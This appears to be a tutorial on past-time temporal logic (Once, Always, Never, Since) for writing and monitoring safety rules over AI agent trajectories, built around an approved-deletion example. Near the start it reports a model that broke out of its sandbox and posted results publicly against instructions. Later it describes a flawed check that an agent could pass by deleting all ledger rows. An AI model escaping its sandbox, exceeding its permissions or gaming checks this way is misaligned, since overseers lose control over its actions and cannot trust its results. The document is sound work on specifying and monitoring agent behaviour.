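# Past-Time Temporal Logic for Specifying Safety Properties of AI Agent Trajectories: Always, Never, Once and Since

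## Trajectories, prefixes and the facts that formulas speak about

Past-time temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what has happened up to a given moment, such as "someone has approved this" or "nobody has withdrawn the approval since". It extends ordinary propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") with a few operators that refer back over a record of events. Philosophers and logicians developed such operators from the 1950s onwards, computer scientists adopted them to specify programs, and researchers now use them to write safety rules for AI agents. Many of those rules concern order. For example, an agent may delete a file only after someone has approved the deletion, or access data only after authentication. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the second example and warns that a plan can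 read fluently and still break such a constraint.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then submitted the results to a public GitHub repository, as the benchmark's rules prescribed. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole session, because checking single actions was no longer enough. The document does not mention temporal logic.

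### Agents, tool calls, states and events

In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. A tool call is one request from the model to that software, such as a request to read a file, send a message or run a query. The software returns the result to the model as new text, and the model then produces another call or stops.

The state is the condition of the agent's surroundings at one moment, such as which files exist and who holds which permission. An event is something that happens at a moment and may change the state. Events include tool calls and anything that people or other programs do during the run, such as a manager clicking "approve". Some events, such as reading a file, leave the files unchanged.

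A trajectory is the finite, ordered record of what an agent and its environment did in one run. Anthropic's engineering guidance on agent evaluations uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of a trial, including the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Dantas and colleagues instead use a "plan", a finite sequence of the agent's own actions, each paired with the state just before it. A trajectory can record a person's approval as an event, but a plan could include it only as part of a state, because approval is not an action of the agent.

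### A five-step example

An agent has the task of clearing out a folder on a shared drive. The folder's owner can approve deletions in that folder and can revoke the approval later. One run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the folder.
2. The owner approves deletions.
3. The agent deletes a file.
4. The owner revokes the approval.
5. The agent deletes a second file.

A rule-writer needs only four atoms to state rules about this run. An atom is a basic statement that is true or false at each step.

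| Step | *read* | *approve* | *delete* | *revoke* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | false | false | true |
| 5 | false | false | true | false |

The atom *delete* means that a deletion takes place at the current step, not that a file is missing. At step 4 the first file is still gone, but *delete* is false because nobody deletes anything then.

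The table can be written as a function L that assigns to each step the set of atoms true at it: L(1) = {*read*}, L(2) = {*approve*}, L(3) = {*delete*}, L(4) = {*revoke*}, L(5) = {*delete*}. The logic evaluates formulas on this function alone. File names, clock times and the agent's reasoning have no effect unless an atom captures them, and every formula has the same verdict on two runs with the same labels.

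Much therefore depends on which atoms are chosen and how a program decides whether each one is true. For *delete*, the name of the tool call is usually enough. Approval is harder to detect if it arrives as a chat message such as "fine, but only the old ones". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, covers TemporalGuard, a system that treats a conversation with an LLM as a trace and translates the messages into atoms before it checks any formula. A mistake in that translation carries over into the verdict, even if the logic is sound.

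The atom *delete* also does not specify which file the agent deleted. This doesn't matter here because the owner's approval covers the whole folder. When approvals apply to single items, the rule-writer needs either more atoms or a way to select the relevant events. *LEANGUARD* (2026) takes the second approach in its system for checking agents' tool calls against policies. The system's operators can be limited to events that share a resource or a conversation, so that events about one order don't affect a rule about another.

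Atoms can describe states as well as events, for instance "the approval is in force". The rule-writer then has to choose which state belongs to each step. If it is the state just after the event, this atom holds at steps 2 and 3. If it is the state just before, which is how Dantas and colleagues pair states with actions, the atom holds at steps 3 and 4, and the revocation becomes visible only at step 5. Either convention works, but mixing them produces one-step errors that are easy to overlook.

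### Prefixes

A prefix is the part of a trajectory from its first step up to and including some step t. The prefix at step 3 of the example consists of *read*, *approve*, *delete*. The example has five such prefixes, one for each step, plus the empty prefix, which has no steps.

The truth of a past-time formula at step t depends only on the prefix that ends at t, so it can change as the run proceeds. "Someone has approved" is false at step 1 and true from step 2 onwards. "Someone has approved and nobody has revoked the approval since" is true at steps 2 and 3, then false at steps 4 and 5. During a run, only the prefix is available, and a past-time formula needs nothing more. A program that has to allow or block the deletion at step 3 can therefore evaluate the formula without waiting for later steps.

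### Outcome and course

One way to judge a run is by its outcome, which Anthropic defines as the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome is a sensible way to test whether the work got done, and it guards against an agent that reports success without doing the work.

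Judging a run by its course means examining the order of its events. On the shared drive, an outcome test inspects the folder after step 5 and finds both files gone, as the task required. The record of the run also shows that the deletion at step 3 had a valid approval and the one at step 5 did not. *LEANGUARD* lists more rules of this type. For example, an agent may have to read a resource before writing to it, or may be allowed to make a certain change only once, even if it retries after an unclear response. *LEANGUARD* argues for past-time operators on the grounds that many policies "cannot be expressed over the current state alone".

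### One event per step

The example puts exactly one event at each step, so each row of the table has a single "true". But the logic allows any set of atoms to hold at one moment, and the modeller chooses the size of a step. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) makes the same point about step size in software. A user may treat the assignment y ← f(y) as indivisible, or split it into two steps, t ← y and then y ← f(t), if a second program could interfere between fetching the value and storing it.

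Tool calls raise the same issue. A "move file" call might count as one step, or as a copy followed by a deletion. If it counts as one step and *delete* is false at that step, an agent could empty a folder by moving everything out of it without triggering any rule about *delete*.

A step can easily contain several events, because an agent may issue several calls at once or the logging software may group everything that happened between two model outputs. Merging steps 2 and 3 of the example makes *approve* and *delete* true at the same step and loses their order. The conditions "an approval at this step or earlier" and "an approval at an earlier step" used to agree at every deletion, but at the merged step the first is true and the second false. A rule with the first condition would allow a deletion that ran just before the approval, while a rule with the second would reject one that properly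 followed it. Similarly, a step with both *approve* and *revoke* leaves open whether the approval still stands. Limiting each step to one event removes these ambiguities, provided that the record really contains the order.

A trajectory can also contain steps at which none of the four atoms is true, for instance if the agent checks the remaining disk space between steps 2 and 3. Such a step doesn't affect "someone has approved", but it does affect a condition about the immediately preceding step, which is now the disk check instead of the approval. *LEANGUARD* avoids this by letting its operator PREVIOUS refer to the preceding *relevant* event.

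When several agents work on different machines, their events may have no single true order. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) handles this case by evaluating past-time operators over the "visible causal history" of the participant making a choice, which is roughly the earlier events that could have influenced it. A single sequence is enough for one agent on one drive.

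### Where the logic comes from

The philosopher Arthur Prior began work on a logic of tenses in 1953, as his wife recalled, and published it in *Time and Modality* in 1957. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) traces Prior's motives to an interest in free will and divine foreknowledge. Prior treated a sentence such as "it is raining" as true at some moments and false at others, always relative to a "now". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) gives his four operators: P ("it has at some time been the case that"), H ("it has always been the case that"), and their counterparts for the future, F and G. In the standard reading, P and H cover only moments before the present, but computer scientists usually include the present as well.

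In his 1968 doctoral dissertation, Hans Kamp added two operators, Since and Until, that each connect a pair of statements. He also proved, as Vardi explains, that on a time line like the natural numbers, a temporal language with Since and Until can express exactly what first-order logic can. In first-order logic, one can explicitly write "there is an earlier moment such that" and "for every moment between". Temporal operators that apply to only one statement at a time cannot express as much.

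Temporal logic reached programming with Pnueli's 1977 paper. Until then, as *Time of Time* (2010) recounts, the classical approaches to program correctness compared a program's initial state with its final state. This assumes that the program ends, but operating systems are supposed to keep running. Pnueli therefore modelled an execution as a sequence of states and studied two kinds of property: invariance, where something holds throughout, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow. He adapted an existing tense logic as the formal system.

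The linear temporal logic (LTL) that grew out of this work has only future-time operators. Next φ means that φ holds at the following step. Eventually φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and Globally φ means that φ holds now and at every later step. φ Until ψ means that ψ holds now or later, and that φ holds at every step from now until just before then. Vardi's example, "Globally, if *request* then Eventually *grant*", means that a grant follows every request. Past-time operators are the mirror images of these. *LEANGUARD* uses this symmetry to define the meaning of its policies, feeding the history, newest event first, into a library for ordinary LTL. The practical difference is when a verdict becomes available. At step 3 of the example, the prefix already determines whether an approval has occurred, but not whether "Eventually *revoke*" is true, because that depends on what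 the owner does next.

"The Glory of the Past" (Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck, 1985) brought past operators back to computer science. It extended propositional temporal logic with operators for a bounded past and gave a decision procedure and a complete set of axioms. It also used a normal form to distinguish safety formulas (roughly, "nothing bad happens") from liveness formulas (roughly, "something good eventually happens") by their syntax. "More Past Glories" (Reynolds, 2000) continued the argument for including past operators.

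The advantage of past-time operators is convenience. *Once and for all*, a paper on branching time, opens with the long-known result that these operators add no expressive power to linear temporal logics when formulas are evaluated from the start of a trace. The approval rule, for example, has a future-time version, which requires that no deletion occurs until an approval does, or that no deletion occurs at all. If approvals can be revoked, that version needs another clause forbidding deletions after each revocation until the next approval, if one ever comes. The past-time version is still a single condition on each deletion, that an approval has occurred and no revocation has followed it.

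## The exact meaning of Once, Always, Never and Since

The formula (not *revoke*) Since *approve* expresses the condition "an approval has occurred and no revocation has followed it". We know exactly what a formula means when we know at which steps of any given trajectory it is true. A few definitions determine this for every formula.

### Truth at a step

Take a trajectory with steps 1 to n. As before, L(t) is the set of atoms that are true at step t. The notation L, t ⊨ φ means "φ is true at step t". For atoms and the connectives of ordinary logic, only step t itself matters:

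- L, t ⊨ p exactly when the atom p is in L(t).
- L, t ⊨ not φ exactly when φ is false at t.
- L, t ⊨ φ and ψ exactly when both are true at t.
- L, t ⊨ φ or ψ exactly when at least one of them is true at t.
- L, t ⊨ if φ then ψ exactly when φ is false at t or ψ is true at t.

The temporal operators bring in other steps of the prefix:

- L, t ⊨ Previous φ exactly when t > 1 and L, t−1 ⊨ φ. In words, there is a step just before this one, and φ was true there.
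- L, t ⊨ φ Since ψ exactly when there is a step j with 1 ≤ j ≤ t such that L, j ⊨ ψ, and L, k ⊨ φ for every k with j < k ≤ t. In words, ψ was true at some step, and φ has been true at every step after it, up to and including now.
- L, t ⊨ Once φ exactly when L, j ⊨ φ for at least one j with 1 ≤ j ≤ t.
- L, t ⊨ Always φ exactly when L, j ⊨ φ for every j with 1 ≤ j ≤ t.
- L, t ⊨ Never φ exactly when L, j ⊨ φ for no j with 1 ≤ j ≤ t.

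The step j in the definition of Since is called the witness. φ has to be true at every step after the witness, but not at the witness itself. If ψ is true at the current step, that step can be the witness. There are then no later steps to check, so φ Since ψ is true whatever φ is.

ψ may have been true at several steps, and any of them may serve as the witness. In practice it is enough to check the latest one, because if φ has held ever since an earlier witness, it has also held since the latest. (not *revoke*) Since *approve* therefore means that nobody has revoked after the most recent approval.

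Names and symbols differ between authors. These are the common ones:

| Operator | Other names | Letters and symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Previous | Yesterday, Previously | Y, pre, ● |
| Once | Sometime | O, P, ◆ |
| Always | Historically | H, ■ |
| Since | | S |

Never has no common symbol. Authors write "not Once" or "Always not" instead.

Previous refers to the step before the current one, and a formula can repeat it to refer to earlier steps. *Pure Past Action Masking* (Alechina, 2023) describes an agent that learns to run a water tank and must keep each valve setting for at least three time steps. The agent may open the valve only if the water level is at most 93 and this formula is true: if *close*, then Previous *close* and Previous Previous *close*. The agent may therefore open a closed valve only if it was also closed at the two previous steps.

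*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) uses such formulas in a browser game, where players can cast a spell only when the formula on its card is true. The atoms are runes that the player turns on and off. One card needs rune N to have been on two steps ago, runes L and T to have been on together at some step so far, and rune S to be on now. Suppose the runes on at steps 1 to 4 are {L, T}, {N}, {S} and {S}. The player can use the card at step 4 but not at step 3, because N was off two steps earlier, at step 1.

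### Why Since and Previous suffice

Once, Always and Never are convenient, but Since can replace all of them. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, take only atoms, "true", "not", "or", Previous and Since as basic and treat Once and Always as abbreviations. Here "true" is a formula that holds at every step. The abbreviations, with Never added, are:

- Once φ = true Since φ
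- Always φ = not Once (not φ)
- Never φ = not Once φ

The first abbreviation follows from the definition of Since. "true Since φ" requires a witness, a step at which φ held, and requires "true" to hold at every step after it. Since "true" always holds, only the witness is required, which is the definition of Once. The second abbreviation holds because φ was true at every step exactly when it was false at no step. The third restates the definition of Never. Substituting not-φ for φ in the second abbreviation gives Always (not φ) = not Once φ, so "Never φ" and "Always not φ" are the same formula.

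Previous can't be dropped either. At the last step of a run, Previous *approve* is false if the run is a single *approve* and true if the run is two *approve* steps. But any formula built only from atoms, Boolean connectives and Since has the same value at every step of both runs. This holds for atoms because every step is the same, and Boolean connectives preserve it. Since preserves it too. At the first step of either run, φ Since ψ has the value of ψ, because there are no earlier steps. At the second *approve*, φ Since ψ is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and ψ was true one step ago. As ψ has the same value at both steps, φ Since ψ again has the value of ψ.

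### The running example

The table evaluates four formulas on the run from the shared drive.

| Step | Event | Previous *approve* | Once *approve* | Never *revoke* | (not *revoke*) Since *approve* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *read* | F | F | T | F |
| 2 | *approve* | F | T | T | T |
| 3 | *delete* | T | T | T | T |
| 4 | *revoke* | F | T | F | F |
| 5 | *delete* | F | T | F | F |

Previous *approve* is true only at step 3, directly after the approval. It has no memory beyond one step.

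The formula Once *approve* becomes true at step 2, when the owner approves, because Once includes the current step. It stays true at every later step, even after the revocation at step 4, because the owner did approve at step 2.

Never *revoke* is true until step 4, when the owner revokes the approval and it becomes false. It is still false at step 5, although nobody revokes anything at that step, because the prefix includes step 4.

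The Since formula is false at step 1, true at steps 2 and 3, and false at steps 4 and 5. At step 1 it has no witness. At step 2 the approval is the witness. At step 3 the witness is still step 2, and "not *revoke*" has held since then because the only later step is a deletion. At step 4 "not *revoke*" fails, and there is no newer approval to serve as the witness. At step 5 "not *revoke*" is true again, but the formula remains false because the revocation at step 4 came after the approval at step 2.

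The Since formula in the last column is not equivalent to "Once *approve* and Never *revoke*", although the two have the same values in this run. Suppose that the owner approves again at step 6 and the agent deletes another file at step 7. The Since formula is true at both steps, with step 6 as its new witness. "Once *approve* and Never *revoke*" stays false for the rest of the run because of the revocation at step 4, so a rule that used it would withdraw the permission permanently.

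### "At least once" and "exactly once"

*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026), a paper on generating strategies from temporal specifications, describes the operator Once as "at least once in the past". Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, a monitoring tool for C++ and Python, adds that the current time point counts. In ordinary English, "once" often means "one time only", as in "you may change the order once", and can also mean "as soon as", but the operator has neither meaning.

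The agent in the running example deletes files at steps 3 and 5. Once *delete* is true from step 3 onwards, and the second deletion makes no difference. To express "exactly once", a formula has to rule out a repeat:

Once *delete* and Never (*delete* and Previous Once *delete*)

The part in brackets is true at any deletion that has another deletion before it. On the example, the whole formula has the values F F T T F. Without its first half, it means "at most once" and has the values T T T T F. Both versions count steps that contain a deletion, so two deletions at the same step count as one.

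Planning languages give these meanings different names. For example, PDDL, the language for describing planning problems used in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025), has a Sometime constraint and an AtMostOnce constraint.

### "Never" means "not so far"

Never *revoke* is true at step 3, but that doesn't guarantee it will be true at step 4. A later step can make Never or Always false, and after that they stay false. Once can start out false, but when it is true of an atom it stays true. The same goes for any φ that refers only to the past, because later events can't change whether φ was true at an earlier step.

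Since can change in both directions any number of times, as the owner approves, revokes and approves again.

Nesting can produce formulas that are weaker than they sound. Once (Never *revoke*) means that at some step up to now, nobody had yet revoked anything. This was true at step 1, so the formula is true at all five steps, including those after the revocation. In general, Once (Always φ) is true exactly when φ was true at step 1.

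### Past-time Always and future-time Globally

Always φ at step t covers steps 1 to t. Globally φ, the operator of ordinary linear temporal logic, covers steps t to n. On the example, the two give very different results for "not *revoke*":

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (not *revoke*) | T | T | T | F | F |
| Globally (not *revoke*) | F | F | F | F | T |

Globally (not *revoke*) is false at step 1 because a revocation comes later, and true at step 5 because none occurs from then on. Its values also depend on where the record ends. If the record ended at step 3, it would be true at all three steps. Always has the same values at steps 1 to 3 in both the short record and the full one.

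The word "always" refers to different operators in different papers. In the specification language of Ulus, the keyword "always" means the past-time operator. Nemati and Dam (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic*, also use Always for the past. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking the traces of tool-using agents, has only future-time operators, and its Globally covers the current position and all later ones. In *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces specifications for AI agents' skills, "always" covers every event in the trace, and separate operators mean "at some earlier point" and "at some later point".

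### Does the current step count?

All the operators defined above except Previous are non-strict, meaning they include the current step. Strict operators, such as Prior's P and H in their standard reading, exclude it.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, takes strict Since as basic. Its witness must lie before the current step, and φ has to hold only at the steps strictly between the witness and now. Whether φ is true at the current step is irrelevant. Writing S⁺ for strict Since, one can translate between the two versions:

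- φ S⁺ ψ = Previous (φ Since ψ)
- φ Since ψ = ψ or (φ and (φ S⁺ ψ))
- Previous φ = false S⁺ φ

In the last line, "false" would have to hold at every step between the witness and now. It can't hold at any step, so the witness must be the step just before now. This is why Bollig needs no separate operator for Previous. He also prefers strict operators because they carry over more easily to logics with clock times, where a rule may limit the time since the closest earlier occurrence of an event.

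For step-by-step records, the choice between strict and non-strict operators is a matter of convenience, provided that the non-strict language includes Previous. *Automata and temporal logic over arbitrary linear time* (2011) notes that strict operators can express more on arbitrary orderings, which include dense time, where no moment comes just before another.

In the example, strict Once *approve* has the values F F T T T, one step later than the non-strict version. The strict formula (not *revoke*) S⁺ *approve* has the values F F T T F, while ordinary Since has F T T F F. These two Since formulas match the two conventions for the atom "the approval is in force". The strict formula describes the state just before each event, and the non-strict formula describes the state just after it. They differ only at steps 2 and 4, where the owner approves and revokes, so they agree at both deletions.

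The difference matters more when a rule compares an event with earlier events of the same type. The retail policy in *LEANGUARD* lets an agent modify each order at most once. The system keeps the proposed call separate from the history of earlier events, so a rule can permit a modification only if Once *modify* is false in that history. If a monitor instead adds the call to the trajectory as the current step before checking the same rule, non-strict Once *modify* is true at every modification, and the rule blocks even the first. Replacing it with Previous Once *modify* fixes this by checking only earlier steps.

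*LEANGUARD* records an admitted call as part of the past before the tool runs, so that the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while the outcome of its first attempt is still unknown.

### Order, sides and brackets

Swapping the two sides of Since changes its meaning. The formula *approve* Since (not *revoke*) is true if "not *revoke*" held at some step and *approve* has held at every step after it. On the example its values are T T T F T. It is true at step 1, before any approval, and at step 5, after the revocation, because "not *revoke*" holds at both steps and the current step can be the witness. As a test for a valid approval, the formula would let the second deletion through. Some texts write the two sides in the opposite order, so copying a formula without checking the definition can change its meaning.

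"Once *approve* and Once *delete*" contains no information about order. It is true at step 3 of the example, and it would still be true at step 3 if the deletion had come at step 2 and the approval at step 3. Each Once has its own witness, and nothing relates the two. To express order, one operator has to go inside the other:

Once (*delete* and Previous Once *approve*)

This is true at step 3 of the original run, where the deletion has an approval before it, and false at step 3 of the swapped run. Nemati and Dam use a similar formula to state that one event happened before another in a program with several threads:

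(not ψ) Since (ψ and Previous Once φ)

The formula means that φ occurred before the most recent ψ. For a single pair of events, it is equivalent to Once (ψ and Previous Once φ), because a φ that came before any one ψ also came before every later ψ. Neither formula requires *every* ψ to have a φ before it. In the swapped run, both become true at step 5, when the agent deletes the second file, even though the first deletion had no approval.

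"Once (*approve* and *delete*)" requires both atoms to be true at the same step, which never happens when each step has one event. With "or", the position of Once doesn't matter, because "Once (φ or ψ)" is the same as "(Once φ) or (Once ψ)".

Brackets cause errors too, because tools disagree about how to read a formula without them. Consider:

*delete* and not *revoke* Since *approve*

In the notation of Hublet and colleagues, Since binds more tightly than "and", so this formula means "the agent deletes now, and nobody has revoked since an approval". In the language of Ulus, "and" binds more tightly than Since, so the formula means that at every step since an approval, the agent has deleted something and nobody has revoked. If the agent reads a file between the approval and the deletion, the formula is true at the deletion in the first notation and false in the second. Writing the brackets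 is safer.

### From single steps to a whole trajectory

Each formula has a truth value at every step, but a verdict on a whole trajectory requires a single value. The usual convention for past-time formulas is to use the value at the last step. Hublet and colleagues follow this convention when they define a policy as the set of non-empty trajectories for which the formula is true at the last step.

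This convention makes it important to put Always in front of a rule. Take the following rule for the shared drive:

if *delete* then ((not *revoke*) Since *approve*)

The rule is true at steps 1, 2 and 4, where the agent deletes nothing, and at step 3, where the approval is valid. It is false at step 5. If the agent then reads the folder again at step 6, the rule is true at that last step because the agent deletes nothing there, and the run would pass despite the violation at step 5.

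| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | T | T | T | T | F | T |
| Always (rule) | T | T | T | T | F | F |

Always (rule) is true at the last step exactly when the rule held at every step of the run. This is equivalent to Globally (rule) at step 1, because both cover the whole run. Always (rule) first becomes false at the step where the rule is first violated.

Systems meant to run forever have no last step at which to check a past-time formula. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) handles these systems by requiring the formula to be true at the end of every finite prefix. For a finite trajectory, checking a formula at the end of every non-empty prefix is equivalent to checking Always (formula) at the last step.

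## Vacuous truth and the first step

At steps 1 and 4 of the shared-drive example, the rule "if *delete* then ((not *revoke*) Since *approve*)" is true even though no valid approval exists, because the agent deletes nothing at those steps. A formula is vacuously true if it is true only because the situation it covers never arose. The simplest cases occur at the start of a trajectory, where a formula applies to at most one step.

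### The empty prefix and the one-step prefix

The empty prefix is the record before anything has happened. By the usual convention for empty collections, any "at least one" claim about it is false and any "every" claim is true.

| Formula | Empty prefix | One-step prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Previous φ | false | false |
| Once φ | false | same as φ |
| φ Since ψ | false | same as ψ |
| Always φ | true | same as φ |
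| Never φ | true | same as not φ |

Always φ and Never φ are both true on the empty prefix, because it has no step at which φ could be false, which would violate Always φ, or true, which would violate Never φ. After the first step, at most one of them can be true.

An atom such as *delete* has no value on the empty prefix, because there is no current step to evaluate it at. The bare rule "if *delete* then Once *approve*" has no value either, but Always (rule) is true. Many definitions avoid the issue by requiring trajectories to have at least one step.

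On a one-step prefix, Once φ and Always φ both reduce to φ because there is only one step to check. The formula φ Since ψ reduces to ψ because the current step is the only one where ψ could hold.

Empty records occur in practice. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a fault in their own agent harness, the software that runs an agent in a loop and checks its work. A missing configuration variable made the agent process exit without doing anything, and the log recorded four failed attempts though none had taken place. A monitor given the agent's empty record would have passed every rule of the form Always φ or Never φ. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, guards against this by instructing the LLM that judges safety to check first for an empty trajectory and give a warning if it finds one.

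### Another convention for Previous

Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, give Previous φ the same value as φ at the first step. Their monitors may start in the middle of a program's life, and their "best guess" about the unseen past is that nothing was changing. They mention two related atoms, "gate up" and "gate down". If Previous is always false at the first step, then "Previous *gate up*" and "Previous *gate down*" are both false, although the gate must have been in some position.

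This convention suits atoms that describe states, but it can give the wrong result for atoms that describe events. The formula for "at most once", Never (*delete* and Previous Once *delete*), should allow a single deletion. If that deletion happens at step 1, Havelund and Roşu's convention makes Previous Once *delete* true at that step, so the first deletion violates the formula as if it were a repeat.

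Making Previous false at the first step can also cause a problem. The water-tank agent may open a closed valve only if it was also closed at the two previous steps. If the valve starts closed, the agent has to wait until step 3, even if the valve had been closed for hours before the record began. A weak Previous, defined as not Previous (not φ), is true at the first step and would let the agent open the valve immediately. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for the future in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, where the ordinary Next is false at the last step and the weak Next is true. Anyone building a monitor has to choose one convention, because it determines the monitor's initial values.

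### The edge cases of Since

φ Since ψ is true whenever ψ is, whatever the value of φ, which matters when one step contains several events. If the owner approves and revokes at the same step, (not *revoke*) Since *approve* is true there, so the approval wins. If the revocation should win, the rule-writer can use (not *revoke*) Since (*approve* and not *revoke*). Havelund and Roşu have a separate "interval" operator with this meaning, which requires the second event to be absent at the starting step as well.

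φ Since ψ is false if ψ has never been true, even if φ has held at every step. In a run where the owner neither approves nor revokes, "not *revoke*" holds throughout, but (not *revoke*) Since *approve* is false throughout. This is the right result for a permission that someone has to grant.

Some permissions exist until someone withdraws them. Suppose the owner gave the agent standing permission to delete files while setting up the drive, before the record began. The rule should then allow deletions from the first step, stop them after a revocation and allow them again after a new approval. This requires the weak form of Since:

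(φ Since ψ) or Always φ

The ordinary operator is called strong Since when the two need to be told apart. With φ = not *revoke* and ψ = *approve*, they compare as follows on a new run:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | *delete* | *revoke* | *delete* | *approve* | *delete* |
| Strong Since | F | F | F | T | T |
| Weak Since | T | F | F | T | T |

The weak and strong forms of "φ Since ψ" differ only while φ has held at every step and ψ has not yet occurred. On a one-step prefix, the weak form is equivalent to "φ or ψ", and on the empty prefix it is true. Adding "and Once ψ" to the weak form gives the strong form.

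A rule needs the weak form if the default is "allowed", or if ψ may have happened before the record began. Havelund and Roşu illustrate the second case with a web server that a monitor has watched for the last 24 hours. The strong version of their formula requires that the server rebooted during that time and hasn't been down since, so a healthy server that had no reason to reboot fails it. The weak version also accepts a server that was up for the whole period. The weak form would be a mistake for deletions that need the owner's explicit approval, because it allows the agent to delete files at step 1 without approval.

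### Why a run without deletions should pass

The rule "If *delete* then Once *approve*" is true at every step without a deletion, so Always (rule) is true of every run without one, whether the agent only read files, refused the task or crashed at the start.

A prohibition should count as satisfied when the agent never takes the restricted action. A rule against unapproved deletions doesn't require the agent to delete anything. An agent that asks for approval, gets no answer and leaves the files alone has done what the rule-writer wanted, and a verdict of "violated" would penalise it for its restraint. Treating the rule as violated until an approved deletion occurs would also make it useless during a run, since every agent would be in violation from its first step.

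*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent trajectories, defines "safe" in the same way. A trajectory is safe if the agent takes no unsafe action, and this explicitly includes trajectories where the agent refuses or ignores a risky instruction.

Shadow, a tool for checking agent traces, documents this choice for its rule "must call before", which requires one tool call to precede another. Its logic has no past-time operators, so the rule uses Until. Strong Until, the ordinary version, requires the awaited event to happen eventually. Weak Until also accepts runs in which it never happens, as long as the first condition holds to the end. According to Shadow's *Finite-trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTLf)*, the tool translates the rule into "not *B* weak-Until *A*", so that a run with neither call is "vacuously safe". With *approve* as A and *delete* as B, the two versions give these verdicts:

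| Run | Weak Until | Strong Until |
|---|---|---|
| No approval, no deletion | pass | fail |
| Approval, no deletion | pass | pass |
| Approval, then deletion | pass | pass |
| Deletion, no approval | fail | fail |

The weak version is equivalent to the past-time rule Always (if *delete* then Once *approve*). The strong version also requires an approval to occur at some point, even if the agent never deletes anything.

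A vacuous pass can be permanent. Winkler and colleagues call a formula "currently satisfied" if it is true of the record so far but some continuation could violate it, and "permanently satisfied" if it is true and no continuation could violate it. The rule "Always (if *delete* then Once *approve*)" is currently satisfied after a first step in which the agent only reads. It becomes permanently satisfied when the owner approves, because every later deletion then has an approval before it. If the agent never deletes anything afterwards, the permanent pass is still vacuous.

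### What a pass rate can hide

A pass rate can overstate how careful an agent is. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs. It deletes nothing in 60, deletes with approval in 36, and deletes without approval in 4. The rule holds in 96 runs, a pass rate of 96%. But only 40 runs contain a deletion, and the agent has approval in 36 of those, or 90%.

Other agents can have similar overall rates for different reasons:

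| Agent | No deletion | Approved deletion | Unapproved deletion | Pass rate, all runs | Pass rate, runs with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 96% | 90% |
| B | 90 | 6 | 4 | 96% | 60% |
| C | 80 | 18 | 2 | 98% | 90% |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined |

Agents A and B have the same overall rate, but B lacks approval in 4 of the 10 runs in which it deletes. Agent C appears safer than A only because it deletes half as often. Nothing is known about how D would handle a deletion.

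The figure of 4 in 100 estimates how often this mix of tasks leads to an unapproved deletion. An owner about to give agent A a job with a deletion in every run should expect a rate closer to 1 in 10. This second estimate is less certain. With 4 violations in 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is about 4% to 23%.

Even the 90% can mislead, because the agent decides whether a run contains a deletion. Suppose that in 20 of A's 60 runs without a deletion, the task called for one but the agent didn't delete anything because it had no approval. The 90% leaves out these runs, which are some of the best examples of care in the set. If they are counted along with the 40 runs that contain a deletion, the agent acted correctly in 56 of 60 runs, or 93%.

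Vacuous passes are also hard to spot by reading a check's code. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a check for an agent that had to repair a set of accounts. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The prompt prohibited deleting rows, but the check didn't enforce this. Because each condition is correct, a reviewer reading line by line finds nothing wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks with this kind of defect in their own catalogue, in code that had already passed review and shipped.

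In another case from *Bounded Loops*, the check's own design made it pass vacuously. The check was meant to catch invented legal citations, but its search pattern was built from a list of known law reports. An invented case from a report that wasn't on the list never matched the pattern, so the check examined nothing and passed the document. An atom can fail in the same way. If *delete* misses files that the agent removes with a shell command, the approval rule is vacuously true however many files the agent removes that way.

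### Vacuity detection

Engineers who verify hardware met this problem in the 1990s while using model checking, in which a program checks whether every possible execution of a system satisfies a formula. A formula can pass this check for the wrong reason. For example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a circuit that never receives a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) recounts that Beatty and Bryant described this case in 1994 as "antecedent failure", and that Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh extended the idea to other temporal formulas in work published in 1997 and 2001. Beer and colleagues reported that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

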